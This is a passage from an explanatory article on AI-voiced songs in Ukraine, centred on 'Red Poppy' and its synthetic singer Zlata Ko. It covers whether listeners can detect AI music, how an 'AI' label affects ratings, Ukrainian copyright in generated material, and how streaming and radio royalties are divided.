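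Human singers from Russia have a much larger audience in Ukraine than any AI song known to come from Russia. These singers dominated the Spotify chart at the start of autumn, and "Red Poppy" was the only AI song that Obozrevatel identified in it. The Telegram channel that put AI tracks at under 10 percent counted 18 percent of the songs in Apple Music's list for the year as Russian.

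## Can listeners tell an AI voice, and do they care?

Most people can't reliably pick out AI songs, so Monatik's father-in-law, who enjoyed them without knowing where they came from, is probably typical. It is less clear whether he would have liked them less if he had known. In experiments, an "AI" label often lowers people's ratings a little, but several found no clear effect.

### What the 97 percent failed

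The best-known evidence is a survey the polling company Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer in October 2025. Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and had to decide which were AI. Deezer (2025) announced that 97 percent failed.

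Some of the 97 percent who failed Deezer's test may still have heard a difference. If passing meant judging all three tracks correctly, as Deezer's description suggests, a person who got two right still failed. Under that rule, someone who tossed a coin for each track would have a 12.5 percent chance of passing, so the actual pass rate of 3 percent was worse than chance.

Listeners could produce this result by assuming that a person is singing unless something sounds wrong. If they call any track human 80 percent of the time, whether or not it is, their chance of getting both AI tracks and the human one right is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 3 percent. "Don't know" answers, if Ipsos allowed them, would also have lowered the pass rate.

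The Independent described the task differently, reporting that 97 percent failed to pick out the human-made track. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time at that task, so a 97 percent failure rate seems unlikely unless the human track sounded much more artificial than the other two.

The test was also small, with only three tracks. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Listeners might do better or worse with a current pop song.

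In the same survey, 52 percent felt uncomfortable at being unable to tell the difference, 80 percent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 51 percent expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic music to streaming services. Among streaming users, 40 percent said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, but 66 percent said they would try it at least once out of curiosity. These questions were about music made entirely by AI, so the answers may not apply to "Red Poppy".

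Deezer had an interest in these results. It was advertising itself as the only streaming service that detected and tagged AI music, and it had applied for two patents on its detector. Listeners who can't hear the difference and want labels have a good reason to choose Deezer. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Ipsos used quotas to make each national sample representative. But the listening test came first, and if people learned that they had failed it before they answered the question about labels, they may have been keener on labels as a result.

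Deezer's eight-country survey did not include Ukraine, and there seems to be no comparable Ukrainian survey. Ukrainian articles on the subject, including 24 Kanal's, use Deezer's figures instead.

### Better tests of the ear

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more careful test at a Brazilian university (*Echoes of Humanity*, 2025). They collected AI songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit, and human songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each participant heard four pairs, each with one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random, and the other two matched songs that software had rated as very similar. Participants could name either song as the AI one, answer "both" or "neither", or say they couldn't tell.

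The researchers analysed answers from 308 people. All had passed an attention check by recognising the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and none had heard the test songs before. When they named one song in a pair as AI, they were right 53 percent of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance. They were right 66 percent of the time for similar pairs, and 75 percent for similar pairs with lyrics. Similar songs may be easier to judge because fewer other differences distract the listener.

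Those percentages leave out the 43 percent of answers that named neither song alone. Counting every answer, only about 34 percent were right.

With other factors held constant, people who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a right answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) of people with less than a year's experience. People who already knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't. Each extra year of age lowered the odds by about 3 percent, so a 60-year-old had roughly 40 percent of the odds of a similar 30-year-old. Monatik's father-in-law is probably in the older group that finds this hardest, though nobody has reported his age.

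Participants mentioned the vocals most often when they explained their choices, and those who focused on vocals and technical details were more often right. A synthetic singer like Zlata Ko may therefore be easier to notice than generated drums. But the AI songs dated from 2023 to early 2025, and song generators have improved since. The participants also knew that some of the music was AI-made and spent about three minutes on each pair, so casual listeners would probably do worse.

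Listeners may find it even harder to identify a song that mixes human and AI work. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of listeners. In one of them, 57 people found tracks made jointly by people and AI particularly difficult to identify. That study used a small convenience sample and had limited control over how comparable the tracks were.

Ruslan Herasymenko, content director of the Ukrainian station Radio Relax, told Ekonomichna Pravda that an experienced music editor can identify AI tracks by ear for now, though this will get harder, according to the reprint on slovo.odessa.ua. The Brazilian results for experienced players make his claim about identifying tracks believable for complete recordings.

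It is much less believable that listeners can tell from a melody alone whether software wrote it. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 short melodies to 71 musically trained listeners. A composer had written some of them, a program trained on the composer's earlier vocal works had generated others, and the composer had revised the program's output for the rest. The listeners' guesses about the generated and revised melodies were close to random, and they misjudged 55 percent of the human ones. The program imitated one composer, which may have made the task harder than usual. The coaches at Petrova's audition had only the melody and words to go on, so they probably couldn't have told by ear whether software had written the tune.

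### Does an "AI" label spoil the music?

People who like a piece of music tend to think a person made it. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) describes an experiment in which 32 of the 34 people who preferred a calm AI track to a human one believed that the AI track was the human one. Monatik's father-in-law may have made the same assumption. Chang and Jing found that listeners gave higher ratings to melodies they attributed to a human composer, even though all the melodies were AI-generated.

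These results don't show whether the belief made people like the music or whether liking it led them to the belief. To find out, researchers play the same music to people under different labels.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) tested whether labelling music as AI-made affects how much people like it. They used 76 AI-made instrumentals and 178 listeners, who rated 18 excerpts each. Those who thought they were hearing AI music gave it an average of 2.88 out of 5 for liking, while those who thought they were hearing film soundtracks gave the same music 3.18. After the researchers allowed for personality, musical habits and attitudes to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. Listeners' general attitude to AI still reliably predicted how much they liked the music, whatever the label.

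One weakness is that the word "soundtrack" may have appealed to people for reasons unrelated to human authorship. The software also affected ratings more than the label did. Listeners rated Suno's excerpts 0.59 points higher than those from a rival program, Stable Audio.

For *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (2026), Wu and Holmes played eight piano clips to 300 people in the United States. Four were by composers such as Mozart and Ravel, and software had composed the other four. Each clip was labelled "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and the label was false half the time. Listeners imagined a story during 57 percent of the clips labelled human and 50 percent of those labelled AI. They also rated their stories as less engaging under the AI label, at 3.23 out of 6 compared with 3.42. The effect was much the same whether a person or software had composed the music.

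Neither of those experiments included singing. *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) tested three pop songs with vocals on 400 people in Britain and the United States. The lyrics were in Norwegian so that nobody would understand them. Half the participants read that a human musician had created and performed the songs, and the other half read that an AI model had. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in liking, perceived beauty or emotional response.

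The label may still have had an effect. With a neutral description, liking was about 4 points out of 100 lower in the AI group, with an uncertainty range from a 10-point drop to a 2-point rise. The researchers had also used software to change the singers' voices in every song. If the voices sounded slightly artificial, some people may have doubted the "human" label.

The three experiments seem to disagree, but their estimates are similar when each is a share of its rating scale.

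| Experiment | Music | What listeners rated | Drop under the AI label, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | AI instrumentals | Liking | 7.5%, or 5% after adjustment (not significant) |
| Wu and Holmes | Human and AI piano clips | Engagement with an imagined story | 4% |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | Sung pop in Norwegian | Liking, with a neutral description | 4% (not significant) |

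The penalty also seems to depend on the type of music. In experiments described by He and Sun, an AI label lowered liking for classical pieces but had little or no effect on some electronic music. The evidence for pop is less clear. In a study of 64 people who heard eight AI-generated pop songs, the AI label brought no general penalty and raised ratings for positive emotion. The participants were university students in Singapore, as PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* notes, and people elsewhere may react differently. But a 2026 working paper by Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement found that people would pay less for music once they knew it was AI-generated, and that pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* summarises the paper.

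People can enjoy a song and still not want to support it. In another study that He and Sun review, people's initial resistance to AI music weakened after they heard it, but some remained reluctant to endorse it. That could help explain why 40 percent of streaming users say they would skip AI music while AI songs do well in the charts. Many listeners may also not know that the songs they are playing are AI-made. The success of "Red Poppy" shows that a lot of people liked it, but not how many knew about Zlata Ko.

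Monatik didn't say whether his father-in-law was ever told the truth or, if so, how he reacted. He would probably go on enjoying the songs if he has nothing against AI in general, but the news might matter more if he dislikes it.

### Does a song need a person behind it?

Pivovarov and Karol both wanted Petrova to sing songs by people, but the press accounts include little argument for why a song's author has to be human. The music critic Oleksii Bondarenko gave one in Ekonomichna Pravda's article. Bondarenko accepts AI as a tool, since producers now routinely use it for individual parts and effects, and many people who generate a tune or lyrics finish the track themselves. But Bondarenko thinks fully generated artists have no cultural value because they have no personality behind them.

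This is a narrower objection than Pivovarov's. If the credits for "Red Poppy" are right, it applies at most to Zlata Ko.

One reason to care about the person singing is that a song can tell people something. A singer who has lost someone can mean the words of a sad song, and a program can't. Listeners do seem to respond to this. Wu and Holmes found that people heard less intention to communicate in music with an AI label, and their further analysis suggests that this may be why listeners imagined fewer stories. But pop singers often perform other people's words about experiences they never had themselves, and audiences don't usually mind. A listener can also be moved by a synthetic voice while believing it is human. Whether that listener has lost anything is a matter of opinion, but many people would feel cheated when they found out, which is a strong reason to label AI songs and a weaker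 reason to reject them.

Another reason to care is respect for skill and work. One Threads commenter cited in Fokus wrote that music is more than a voice and a beautiful sound, and that people's talent, emotions and enormous labour matter. Effort alone doesn't make a song good, but audiences often admire a performance partly because it is difficult, and they can't admire a program's singing in the same way.

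According to Styler, Mogilevskaya called AI music fashionable and said she saw no reason to condemn Petrova for singing it. She could have made a stronger case by arguing that music has always absorbed new tools or that listeners should judge only what they hear, but she makes neither argument in the press accounts. She has used AI herself to make a music video, 24 Kanal reports.

Musicians and critics once complained about synthesizers, drum machines and pitch correction, which are all now ordinary in pop. That history gives some support to the argument that AI is just another new tool. But a synthesizer still needs someone to choose the notes, while a song generator can choose the notes, the words and how to sing them. The comparison works well for Plisakin if he wrote the tune and used software only for a voice, but badly for a channel that generates songs in bulk.

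Sviatoslav Vakarchuk, leader of the Ukrainian band Okean Elzy, told 24 Kanal that if AI produced music in the band's style and people liked it as much or more, that would be their choice, and nobody could take away a person's right to create. Other musicians in the same article doubt that AI can do much more than imitate. Albert Tsukrenko says it picks out something average from existing hits. The singer Jerry Heil sees this as a chance for musicians to drop clichés and try what AI can't yet do.

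When listeners choose for themselves, they don't judge a song by its sound alone. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment, reading that a human musician had behaved badly lowered liking for the song by about 8 points out of 100. Many Ukrainians also avoid Russian singers, however good the song is. If a singer's conduct or nationality can be a fair reason to turn a song off, so can the use of AI. Listeners can't make that choice unless they know AI was used, so people on either side of this argument have reason to want labels.

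Experiments can measure whether people notice AI and how much they enjoy a song, but not its artistic worth. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that judging music by whether it can pass as human equates being indistinguishable with artistic success, and rewards imitation over creativity. So a song isn't good just because 97 percent of people mistake it for human work, or bad because people rate the same recording slightly lower when it is labeled as AI.

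What deserves a place on The Voice of the Country depends on what the show is for, so experiments can't settle that either. If the show exists partly to promote Ukrainian songwriting, Pivovarov has a good reason to care who wrote the songs, although "Red Poppy" would then probably qualify. If it exists to find singers, the coaches should mainly judge what the contestant does with the song. The blind auditions are better suited to finding singers.

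## Who owns an AI-voiced song, and do such songs take income from musicians?

Ownership of "Red Poppy" is split under Ukrainian law. Its credited writer, Plisakin, has rights in the words and melody, Leliuk in his own singing, and whoever produced the recording in its sound. Zlata Ko has no rights, because only a human can be an author or a performer. The song earns money for a songwriter and a male singer, but apparently not for any woman who sang the other part. It is much less certain whether AI songs have lowered musicians' income in general.

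### The author, the performer and the producer

The three rights come from Ukraine's law *On Copyright and Related Rights*, in force since 1 January 2023. Authors don't have to register a song to own it. The person whose name appears on a copy counts as the author unless there is evidence to the contrary. So if the official credits match those in the press, Plisakin doesn't have to prove that he wrote "Red Poppy" without software.

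An author decides who may copy, perform, broadcast or rearrange a song. Plisakin could sell that control to a publisher, but authors can't sell the right to be credited or fairly paid. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

A performer is a person who sings, plays or otherwise presents a work, and each performance creates a new right. Petrova acquired such a right in her audition performance, though her contract with the show may have transferred the economic part of it.

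The producer is the person or company that initiates a recording and takes responsibility for it. The legal definition of a recording includes sounds that nobody performed, so the producer's right should cover Zlata Ko's voice as well as Leliuk's. No outlet has reported who produced the original version. The rights of performers and producers last 50 years. If a recording is released within 50 years of being made, the term starts the January after its release, so the rights in a recording released in May 2026 run to the end of 2076.

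### Ukraine's right in computer-generated objects

Article 33 of the same law created a separate right for what it calls non-original objects generated by a computer program. Such an object must differ from similar existing ones, and the program must have produced it without a person's direct participation. The right doesn't cover works that people create with the help of computers.

The right lasts 25 years from the January after the program generates the object. It covers the same uses as an author's economic rights, including copying, performance, broadcasting and adaptation, but nobody can demand credit as the object's author.

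Article 33 allows several possible owners of the right, with no single default: the program's authors, their heirs, a company that bought the rights to the program, or a lawful user. AIPPI's *Sui Generis* explains that a lawful user can be the person who started the generation. In practice, the software's terms of service may decide who owns the right, according to *Рекомендації щодо відповідального використання ШІ*, guidance on AI and intellectual property from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and its partners (2024). The contract with the software company is therefore the first place for a musician to check who owns a generated vocal.

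People in Ukraine can't assume that an AI-composed tune is free to use. In the United States, by contrast, the authorities refused copyright for an artwork made by an AI system, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's appeal, according to sud.ua's *Як законодавство та судова практика регулюють авторське право на ШІ-контент*. A singer might therefore need permission in Ukraine to perform a fully generated tune that anyone may sing in the United States.

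Lawyers disagree about how much a person must contribute before ordinary copyright applies instead. Under the ministry's guidance, even minimal participation in the creative decisions is enough. The guidance's examples are graphics editors and computer-aided design, in which a person still shapes the result directly, so it is unclear whether a short prompt would qualify. According to Chambers, the person must make a substantial creative contribution, but can do so by prompting or editing the output.

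Ukrainian courts have not yet settled who owns an AI-voiced song. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues, 2026) found no landmark Ukrainian copyright decisions on AI. The country's intellectual property office has registered works that combine human and AI-generated material, according to The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024).

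The law was still in force on 2 December 2026, when Закон і Бізнес reported on a draft replacement in *Авторам дозволять розривати договір, якщо твір не використовують*. The economy ministry had opened the draft for comment on 23 November. The draft would reorganise the right in AI-generated objects and change how long some music rights last, as part of aligning Ukrainian law with EU law by the end of 2027. A draft Civil Code would also recognise a special right in AI output. It would let developers train AI on such output without permission, though owners could forbid commercial users from doing so, according to sud.ua's *У новому Цивільному Кодексі дозволять використовувати контент ШІ без згоди автора*.

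### Who holds what in "Red Poppy"

If Plisakin wrote the song himself, Article 33 does not apply to the words and melody, but it could apply to the female vocal and perhaps the backing, depending on how the group made them.

If the group used voice conversion, whoever sang the woman's part has a good claim to count as a performer, even though listeners can't recognise the voice. "Zlata Ko" would then be closer to a pseudonym than to an imaginary singer, and the person behind it could ask for credit and a share of the money.

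If software sang a melody that Plisakin supplied, the melody would still be his, but nobody performed the vocal, and it might fall under Article 33. If a program composed the melody from a prompt, Plisakin might have only the 25-year right in it, and only if the software's terms gave that right to the user. He could still charge people for using the melody until the right expired.

The Article 33 right may add little protection for the original recording in practice, because anyone who copied Zlata Ko's singing would be copying part of the recording, which the producer's right already protects for twice as long.

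| Part | Original version | Skylerr version | Protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and melody | Plisakin, or a company that bought the economic rights | The same | 70 years after Plisakin's death |
| Male vocal | Leliuk | Leliuk, if he is the singer | End of 2076 |
| Female vocal | No performer, unless someone sang it for voice conversion; possibly an Article 33 right | Skylerr | End of 2076 for a performance, end of 2051 under Article 33 |
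| Recording as a whole | Its producer, whom nobody has named | The new version's producer, also unnamed | End of 2076 |

The dates assume that the group generated the voice in 2026 and that Plisakin wrote the song.

UA.News quotes Skylerr as saying she "didn't purchase the rights to this song". A singer needs permission to record a song but doesn't need to own it, so her comment doesn't mean she used it improperly, and she recorded this one with the songwriter's own group. Such permission normally has to be in writing or in electronic form, and nobody has published an agreement. Her comment suggests that she doesn't control the composition. Plisakin can let other singers record it, and Skylerr has no claim to income from the original version. She has a performer's right in her own vocal, though she may have transferred parts of it by contract.

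### What a singer or a broadcaster needs

Someone who wants to sing "Red Poppy" at a concert needs permission to use the words and melody. Plisakin, a publisher or a collective management organisation (a body that licenses songs for many authors and passes the fees on to them) can give it. The singer doesn't need permission from Leliuk or the original's producer, because a live singer doesn't use their recording.

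A television show needs further permissions. 1+1 recorded Petrova's performance, broadcast it and made the programme available on demand, and the owner of the composition can allow or forbid each of these uses separately. A new arrangement also requires permission. If the show had played an instrumental track taken from the original recording, it would also have needed the producer's agreement. Unauthorised use of other people's backing tracks is a persistent problem in Ukraine, according to an interview with the copyright lawyer Olena Spesyvtseva on poglyad.te.ua.

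A radio station that plays the original recording needs the author's permission. It doesn't need the consent of the performers or the producer, but it has to pay them. The law gives half of that payment to the performers and half to the producer. If a recording contains no human performance, the producer gets all of it.

Suppose stations pay 100 hryvnias for playing each of three recordings. The first has two human singers, the second has one human and one synthetic singer, and software made all of the third. For simplicity, the singers are the only performers and share the performers' half of the payment equally.

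| Recording | Producer | Male singer | Female singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human singers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One human, one synthetic | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Entirely generated | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The producer gains no extra radio income by replacing only one of two singers, since the remaining singer collects the whole performers' half. Leliuk may therefore earn more from airplay of the original than he would have with a human partner. Replacing every performer doubles the producer's share, from half to all. Lawmakers may have written this rule with recordings of birdsong or machinery in mind, but it now gives producers a financial reason to leave performers out.

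Ruslan Herasymenko of Radio Relax told Ekonomichna Pravda that the stations in the company's group report every quarter on the music they use. He said he hoped the money reaches the right authors and performers. The government is preparing a bill to make the organisations that distribute this money more open and punctual, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Україна готує нові правила колективного управління авторськими правами*.

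### How a streaming pool works

Most streaming services use pro-rata payment. They pool the money from subscriptions and advertising and divide it according to each recording's share of all plays. Oleksii Kyrychenko, a musician and co-founder of the Ukrainian label Hrai, described the system in the Ekonomichna Pravda article that slovo.odessa.ua reprinted. A play counts after 30 seconds. The service keeps 30 percent of the money, and the distributor or label then takes a cut before the artist gets anything.

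If the pool is 100 and AI songs get 9 percent of plays, 9 goes to those songs and 91 to all other recordings. If every musician lost listeners at the same rate, a musician who had 1 percent of plays before AI songs arrived would receive 0.91 instead of 1.

Other musicians can lose money even if people play their songs just as often. Suppose people still play human recordings 1,000 times and also play AI songs 99 times while cooking or driving. The AI songs again make up 9 percent of the plays, and the same pool of money is split among more plays.

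| Situation | Pool | Plays of other recordings | Plays of AI songs | Other recordings receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Listeners switch to AI songs | 100 | 910 | 90 | 91 |
| AI songs are extra listening | 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 91 |
| Extra listening, and the pool grows by 5% | 105 | 1,000 | 99 | 95.5 |
| Extra listening, and the pool grows by 10% | 110 | 1,000 | 99 | 100.1 |

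New listening therefore helps other musicians only if it brings in new money, such as subscriptions from people who would not otherwise have paid. In this example, the pool would have to grow by 9.9 percent for other musicians to break even. A service could avoid the problem by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the recordings that subscriber plays. One subscriber listening to AI songs would then not reduce what another subscriber's favourite singer earns.

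The 9 percent in this example matches AI songs' share of plays in the Apple Music chart that Bezodnya studied. AI songs' share of the whole pool is probably much smaller, because a chart leaves out most of the catalogue. Bezodnya's 24 percent for Ukraine would suit this example even less, because it combines three services that don't share a pool.

Not everything an AI song earns is lost to human musicians. Bezodnya's count may include songs like "Red Poppy", which earns money for people who wrote and sang parts of it.

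### What YouTube pays

On its main video site, YouTube mostly shares the advertising revenue from each video with whoever uploaded it or owns the music. Videos don't share a fixed pool, so a view of an AI song doesn't automatically reduce what a human singer earns per view, but the singer loses money if people watch the AI song instead. YouTube's paid music subscriptions work more like the pool described above.

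This difference matters in Ukraine because YouTube accounts for more than half of the plays in Bezodnya's study. The pro-rata example fits Spotify and Apple Music better than YouTube, where Ukrainian AI songs do best.

Kyrychenko estimated from Hrai's catalogue that a thousand plays earn €0.70 to €1 on Spotify, about €1 on YouTube Music and €2 to €2.50 on Apple Music. Ekonomichna Pravda calculated that the three million plays of Amaya Roma's "Night" were worth about $3,000 at the Spotify rate. Experts it interviewed thought that a channel of AI songs with around 60 million YouTube views, bought for a few hundred dollars, could have earned its owner $50,000 to $70,000.

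At the same rate per view, the 49 million YouTube views of "Red Poppy" would have brought in roughly $41,000 to $57,000. The estimate is rough because advertising rates vary with the audience's country and the type of video. It also doesn't show how Plisakin, Leliuk and any label or distributor divided the money.

### Many uploads, few listeners

Uploads of AI music have grown much faster than listening to it. On Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks can make up more than half of a day's uploads but get only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Some gap is expected because streams include decades of older music, but its size suggests that most of these uploads get few plays.

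Tracks with no human listeners can still make money through fraud. A fraudster uploads many tracks and has automated accounts play each one a modest number of times, so that none stands out. A thousand tracks with a thousand plays each would bring in €700 to €1,000 at Kyrychenko's Spotify rate. In a pro-rata system, that money comes out of the payments to every other recording in the pool. AI generators make this fraud cheaper because the fraudster no longer has to find or record the tracks.

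Fully AI-generated tracks had 1 to 3 percent of streams in 2026, and Deezer's 2025 figures put the fraudulent share of their plays at up to 85 percent. If Deezer discards 85 percent of those plays, the rest would earn roughly 0.15 to 0.46 percent of its royalty pool. A service that failed to detect the fraud would pay out the full 1 to 3 percent.

Fully generated tracks on Deezer probably cost other musicians less than half a percent of their streaming income. This estimate can't be applied to Ukraine, where AI songs are far more prominent in the charts, and it excludes partly human songs such as "Red Poppy".

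### How much have musicians lost?

The best-known figure is a forecast that 24 percent of music creators' income will be at risk by 2028. It comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy, which CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, published in December 2024. PMP Strategy estimated the total loss over five years at €10 billion. It also expected AI music to earn about 20 percent of traditional streaming services' revenue by 2028, nearly seven times the top of Deezer's current range for AI music's share of streams. The forecast could still come true if use grows quickly. But CISAC represents songwriters and composers and wants AI companies to pay them, so it has an interest in a high figure.

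Such forecasts also depend on what people would have played instead of AI songs. Someone who chooses an AI dance track over a new song by a Ukrainian singer takes a play from that singer. If they would otherwise have played a Russian hit, an old favourite or nothing, no current Ukrainian musician loses a play, although the extra plays would still dilute payments from a shared pool.

No published estimate of Ukrainian musicians' losses seems to exist. The known earnings of some AI songs are modest for a whole industry but would matter to an individual musician. The $50,000 to $70,000 from one large channel could pay for several albums by a small band. Losses outside streaming may be easier to miss because those plays don't appear in charts. A café or advertiser that generates its own background music pays no royalties to the musicians whose work it would otherwise have used.

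### Lawsuits and licences

Musicians also object that song generators were trained on their recordings without permission or payment. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the generators Suno and Udio in the United States over this. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both generators the following month. The settlements came with licences for new services. In late July 2026 Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and no court had ruled on whether its training was lawful.

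These licences pay the record companies, and how much a musician receives depends on their contract. A Ukrainian songwriter whose music belongs to none of these companies receives nothing from the licences, even if a generator was trained on that music.

Ukrainian law is stricter on paper. According to the ministry's guidance, training can involve copying protected works, which requires a contract unless a legal exception applies. The exception for analysing text and data covers only research. The ministry also argues that exceptions don't cover distributing AI output that competes with the originals. This is guidance rather than a court ruling, and Ukrainian authorities would find it hard to enforce against a foreign company that doesn't publish its training data.

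How the program was trained could also affect who owns Zlata Ko's voice. The Article 33 right goes only to someone who respects the rights in works used "in the process of generating" the object. Lawmakers didn't specify whether that includes works used earlier to train the program. If it does, a group that paid for the software in good faith might not get the right because the software company had trained it on unlicensed works. Nobody has named the program behind Zlata Ko, so it isn't known whether its maker had licences.

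### Whom did "Red Poppy" displace?

On income, Karol was right to recommend songs by Ukrainian authors, because a song on national television brings its author a fee and new listeners. But if the credits are right, "Red Poppy" brings Plisakin both. If Petrova had chosen another Ukrainian song, a different author would have benefited, and Ukrainian authors as a group would have been no better off.

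Karol's advice makes more sense for songs that software composed. When someone performs one of those, the fee can go to a person who typed a prompt, and no songwriter earns anything for the tune.

The group might have hired a singer for "Red Poppy" if it hadn't used a synthetic voice, and how much income she missed would have depended on her contract. With a flat fee, she would have missed that fee and her share of the radio money, which performers can't sign away. If she had negotiated a tenth of the recording's income, she might have earned about $4,000 to $6,000 from the YouTube views alone. If software also made the backing music, some instrumentalists may have lost work too.

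Other singers may have lost plays to the song, as they would to any summer hit. The synthetic voice caused any such loss only if the group could not have released "Red Poppy" without it, or if the song would have been less popular with a human singer.

Songwriters and singers have different interests. A songwriter who can't afford or find a vocalist can use a synthetic voice to release a song and earn money from it. Singers who depend on being hired by songwriters lose that work. Karol appealed on behalf of Ukraine's authors, but singers have more reason to complain about this particular song.
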